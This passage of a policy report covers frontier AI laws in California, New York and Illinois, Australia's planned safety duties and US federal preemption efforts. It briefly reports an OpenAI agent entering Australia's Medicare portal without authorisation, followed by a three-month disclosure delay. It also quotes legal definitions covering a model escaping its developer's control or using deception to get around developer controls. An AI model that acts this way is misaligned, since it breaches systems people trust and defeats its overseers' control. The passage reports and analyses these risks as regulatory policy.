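White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls the July announcement a significant shift from voluntary guidance. The announcement's most detailed commitments concerned data centers' use of power and water and artists' control over their work, not the safety of frontier models.

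The breach seems to have changed the content of the planned law. By late September, officials were considering a requirement to report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The six duties followed in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them as security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluations, quick reporting of incidents, published safety frameworks and compliance with updated standards. The reporting duty is the most directly relevant to OpenAI's three-month silence.

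The government's own review supports this reading. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate and called the incident a "galvanising opportunity" to fix gaps. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider a crime of "failure to prevent" harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

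The breach did little direct damage, since the files held aggregated statistics that have since become public, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. Like the unarmed robot dog in New York, the breach mattered because people were ready to act on it. Australia already had an Office of AI working on standards, and officials could add safety duties to a law they were preparing. This fits Birkland's findings on disasters.

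Foreign laws may have influenced the details. The review has a chapter on international approaches to regulation, and most of the six duties resemble the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. Independent evaluation is an exception, since the AI Act does not require outside evaluators, according to CSIS. The EU's duties had applied for more than a year, and three American states had passed frontier AI laws, when Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space" (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

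As of November, the government had not set the size of the penalties or a date for introducing the bill. Albanese had said in July that legislation would reach Parliament early in 2027.

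## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states had passed frontier AI laws before Australia announced its plans. California acted in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three had unified Democratic governments, as did 16 of the 50 states after the 2025 elections, according to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2025*. If the adopters had been three states chosen at random, the chance of all three having such a government would have been

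(16 × 15 × 14) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.03

Democrats control the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, which fits the idea that party control predicts adoption. But the three states are also among the six most populous, and most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for its law.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, and this "kill switch" requirement was one of the bill's most controversial parts. The state could also have sued developers if a model caused severe harm. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

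Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems (Kiowa County Press), wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and worried about slowing innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related criticism, that a fixed threshold could come to cover ordinary models while missing smaller, more efficiently trained ones.

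Newsom then commissioned a working group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report emphasized transparency and proposed that outside experts evaluate models, but it took no position on particular bills.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the kill switch and mainly required developers to disclose how they manage risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as choosing transparency over restrictions on what models can do. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

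SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Newsom had objected to judging models by their size. It reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which addresses his worry about innovation but not his point that small models can be dangerous. Newsom seems to have cared more about the duties on developers than about the definition of a frontier model.

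### New York's amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. The original text allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two states' approaches at first differed markedly in definitions, duties and penalties.

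Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York's text close to California's and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The IAPP calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital.

New York's amendment is strong evidence that California's law influenced New York's. New York had already written its own rules, so an independent response to the same risks cannot explain why it adopted California's wording. Lobbying could be part of the explanation, because developers already subject to California's rules had good reason to ask New York for the same ones.

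The amendment does not fit two patterns from other research. The "California effect" usually refers to other states adopting a strict standard, but the amendment made New York's law milder. Hansen and colleagues found that legislatures with more staff copy less, but New York's copied despite being among the best staffed in the country. The pressure to copy came from the governor, whose approval the bill needed.

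### What the three laws require

The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) includes operations used for the original training and for later changes to the model. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine the model, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold.

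Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections could be too high if developers find ways to train strong models with less computing power.

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

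Illinois took some of this definition word for word. California's phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, also appears in the Illinois law, SB 315. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modeled on the California and New York laws.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect models from theft and respond to incidents. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, but Illinois requires them to follow the framework they publish. A vague framework may therefore be easier to comply with than a specific one.

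The laws differ mainly in enforcement. The table draws mostly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
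| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, including anonymous internal reports |
| Cities may add their own rules | No | Not addressed | No |

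Frontier AI laws have kept the same core while their enforcement has become stricter, whereas drone warrant laws became weaker as more states passed them. Illinois requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Its deadline for reporting an incident shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

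The audits are Illinois's largest addition. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own framework. It need not establish that the framework is adequate or that the models are safe. A developer with weak safeguards could pass if it described them accurately and covered all the required topics.

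### Similar bills in other states

Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similarly structured bills. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, as Illinois does, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In June 2026, CSIS described both as at an earlier stage, and neither had become law when Illinois acted. Their sponsors will have to file them again in 2027 because both legislatures begin new two-year sessions in January.

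Republican-controlled Utah considered a bill inspired by the California and New York laws, according to Bloomberg Government. The bill did not become law in the 2026 session, which ended before Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law. One failed bill is weak evidence that Republican states will reject these laws, especially since most bills fail in any legislature.

The Illinois votes suggest that regulating frontier AI is not very partisan. The software company Airia reports that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 on May 27, 2026. Democrats held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 of the 40 Republican representatives and 12 of the 19 Republican senators voted for it. But Republicans in a state Democrats control may vote for a bill that will pass anyway, while Republican leaders in states their party controls would have to decide whether to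 bring one to a vote.

UC Davis researchers found that AI bills in Republican and divided states focus on product safety, while those in Democratic states focus on funding and economic development. An interest in safety could make frontier AI rules attractive to Republicans, but the product safety category is broad and may consist mostly of bills on chatbots and other consumer products.

### How developers influenced the laws

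OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers, and two months later it endorsed SB 53.

Industry opposition also helps explain why California and New York do not require outside audits. The first version of the RAISE Act required them, but CSIS reports that the requirement met "fierce opposition" and was not in the signed text. By contrast, leading developers already published safety frameworks, so they had to do little more to comply with a requirement to publish one.

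OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed Illinois's, including its audits, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, an organization that represents startups. OpenAI called the approach a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states in effect set a national standard. By then it had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so a third similar law would cost it less than the first had. Matching state laws could also give Congress a text that developers were willing to accept.

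The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which was less favorable to developers in this respect.

AI companies and investors have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It first targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

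Illinois acted three months later despite the threat of such spending. The threat may have had more effect in states where no bill reached a vote, but there is no way to tell from the three laws that passed.

### Whether the agent incidents changed votes

Most of the known incidents came too late to affect the three laws. OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal three weeks after the Illinois legislature voted on SB 315, and the Australian government learned of it only after Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill.

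In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS says this increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI and led it to consider government reviews before release, although it made them voluntary in June. Illinois legislators voted after the April restriction and before the June decision, so the restriction could have influenced them.

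But SB 315's main provisions came from laws older than Mythos, and California and New York had already considered mandatory audits. The bill also passed by such wide margins that a few changed votes would not have mattered. Mythos may have made the subject seem more urgent, but the law would probably have passed without it.

The Medicare breach could still influence bills in 2027. It also points to a gap that legislators might want to close, because Illinois's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

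- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, so a rule written to prevent another three-month silence would need to cover less serious incidents, as Australia's planned duty might.

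### Federal attempts at preemption

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They put it in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered a problem. He also threatened in the order to withhold broadband and other grants. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money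 under the order.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the next year. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* acknowledges that the order did not stop these laws but credits it with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The claim is doubtful for Texas, which had already chosen a narrower AI law earlier in 2025. Colorado was also under pressure from a lawsuit and strong business opposition. Utah is a more plausible example, because its legislature was considering a frontier AI bill soon after the order and Republicans there had more reason to listen to Trump.

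The White House asked Congress for a preemption law in March 2026, as part of a national policy framework. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

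The draft would replace the three states' frontier AI rules with similar federal ones. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it uses the states' definition of catastrophic risk, including the limits of 50 people and $1 billion, and their revenue threshold of $500 million. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

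State laws can thus influence Congress as well as other states. Two of the draft's six sponsors represent California, which fits Gilardi's point about who sponsors national versions of state policies. Leading members of both parties strongly criticized the draft.

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 senators and at least 260 representatives, according to a column quoted in Political Wire's *The Blue Wave Was Also Staggering at the State Level* (2026). To pass a law, they will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 required to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

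### The argument over a patchwork

Supporters of preemption say companies should not have to follow different AI rules in each state. The Trump administration argues that these differences could hold the United States back in its competition with China. Engine adds that rules for the largest models also affect startups that build products on them.

Opponents object to losing state protections before Congress has shown that it will match them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn existing state protections into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but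 had been unwilling to, according to Springfield Business Journal.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is fairly weak for the frontier AI laws passed so far. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can also base its compliance in each state on the same safety framework. Developers must file separately with different agencies, but none of the differences in the table requires something in one state that another forbids. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the shared template has effectively become a national standard.

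The argument for preemption would be stronger if many states added their own requirements. Ten states with different audit rules, for example, might require ten audits of the same company. Preemption would prevent that, but it would also stop a state from trying a new safeguard, as Illinois did with audits. The main disagreement is therefore more about who may add to the current rules than about the rules themselves.

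All three states have tried to reduce duplication by accepting equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how this works:

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
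3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state rules for as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to do so, it violates state law.

In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Voluntary federal reviews without an audit requirement would not qualify.

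These clauses could help the laws survive in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law preempts a state law because the two conflict, even if Congress did not say so. A conflict is less likely if developers can satisfy the state by following the federal rule. The clauses would not protect the laws if Congress expressly forbade states to regulate frontier AI.

### A projection from party control

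DellaVigna and Kim's model allows a rough comparison of the states that might adopt a law next. Its party control score, which runs from −1 to +1, measures whether states with the same type of government have adopted a law more often than chance would predict. Of the 48 contiguous states the model covers, 15 had unified Democratic governments and 23 had unified Republican ones before the November 2026 elections.

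For a Democratic state without a frontier AI law, 14 of the other 47 states had the same type of government, including all three adopters. Chance could not have produced more than three adopters in that group, so its score was the probability of fewer:

1 − C(14, 3) / C(47, 3) = 1 − 364 / 16,215 ≈ 0.98

For a Republican state, 22 of the other 47 had the same type of government and none had adopted. Its score was minus the probability that at least one of those 22 would have adopted by chance:

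−[1 − C(25, 3) / C(47, 3)] = −(1 − 2,300 / 16,215) ≈ −0.86

Other things being equal, the odds of adoption in the 2010s were about 3.2 times as high in a Democratic state as in a Republican state, based on DellaVigna and Kim's weight of 0.64 on party control (e^(0.64 × 1.84) ≈ 3.2).

The elections changed these figures. *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats* (Nichanian 2026) lists six states where Democrats gained unified control (Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) and five where Republicans lost it (Georgia, Iowa, New Hampshire, Ohio and Texas). *S026* (Ascher 2026) also counts a rise from 16 to 22 unified Democratic governments. The 22 include Hawaii, which is outside the model.

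The last two rows of the next table assume that a state with a party control score of zero has a 5 percent chance of adopting in a given year, close to the average for state policies.

| | Before the elections | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Democratic governments in the model | 15 | 21 |
| Unified Republican governments in the model | 23 | 18 |
| Score for a Democratic state without the law | 0.98 | 0.93 |
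| Score for a Republican state without the law | −0.86 | −0.75 |
| Odds in a Democratic state relative to a Republican one | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Expected new Democratic adopters per year | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Expected new Republican adopters per year | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The odds ratio fell because three Democratic adopters are less surprising when more states have Democratic governments. But the expected number of Democratic adopters rose, because the model now has 18 Democratic states without the law instead of 12. Each has about an 8.7 percent chance of adopting it in a year, compared with 3.2 percent for each Republican state. The 95 percent confidence interval for the party control odds ratio is about 2.0 to 4.2.

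The newly Democratic states may be less likely to act than this suggests, because the model also includes how similarly states vote. In a swing state such as Pennsylvania, probably none of the three adopters is among the 15 states with the most similar presidential vote, which would give it a vote share score of −0.69. DellaVigna and Kim's weight on that score is 0.48, so Pennsylvania's odds would be about 1.3 times those of a state with zero on both scores. A strongly Democratic state with all three adopters among its 15 closest matches would have odds about 2.9 times those of the state with zero on both scores. By this measure, Massachusetts is more likely to act than Michigan, though both have already considered a bill.

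The projection's expected numbers are probably too high for a law that might stop at three or four states, because DellaVigna and Kim left out policies that ended with fewer than five adopters. Their weights therefore come only from laws that spread further than this one has. The projection also depends on Congress not preempting the laws.

Other states may also decide they don't need their own law. Crowell & Moring notes that each of the three laws applies to any developer whose models are available to people in that state, wherever the developer is based. In practice, this includes every major frontier developer. If a company improves its safety practices to satisfy California, people in Pennsylvania benefit too, and their legislators can avoid a fight with industry.

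Illinois passed its own law even though California's already applied to the same companies. The Illinois law lets the state fine those companies and receive their incident reports, and it requires audits, which neither earlier law did. A fourth state would gain less by repeating those rules, unless it wanted to enforce them itself or add a new one.
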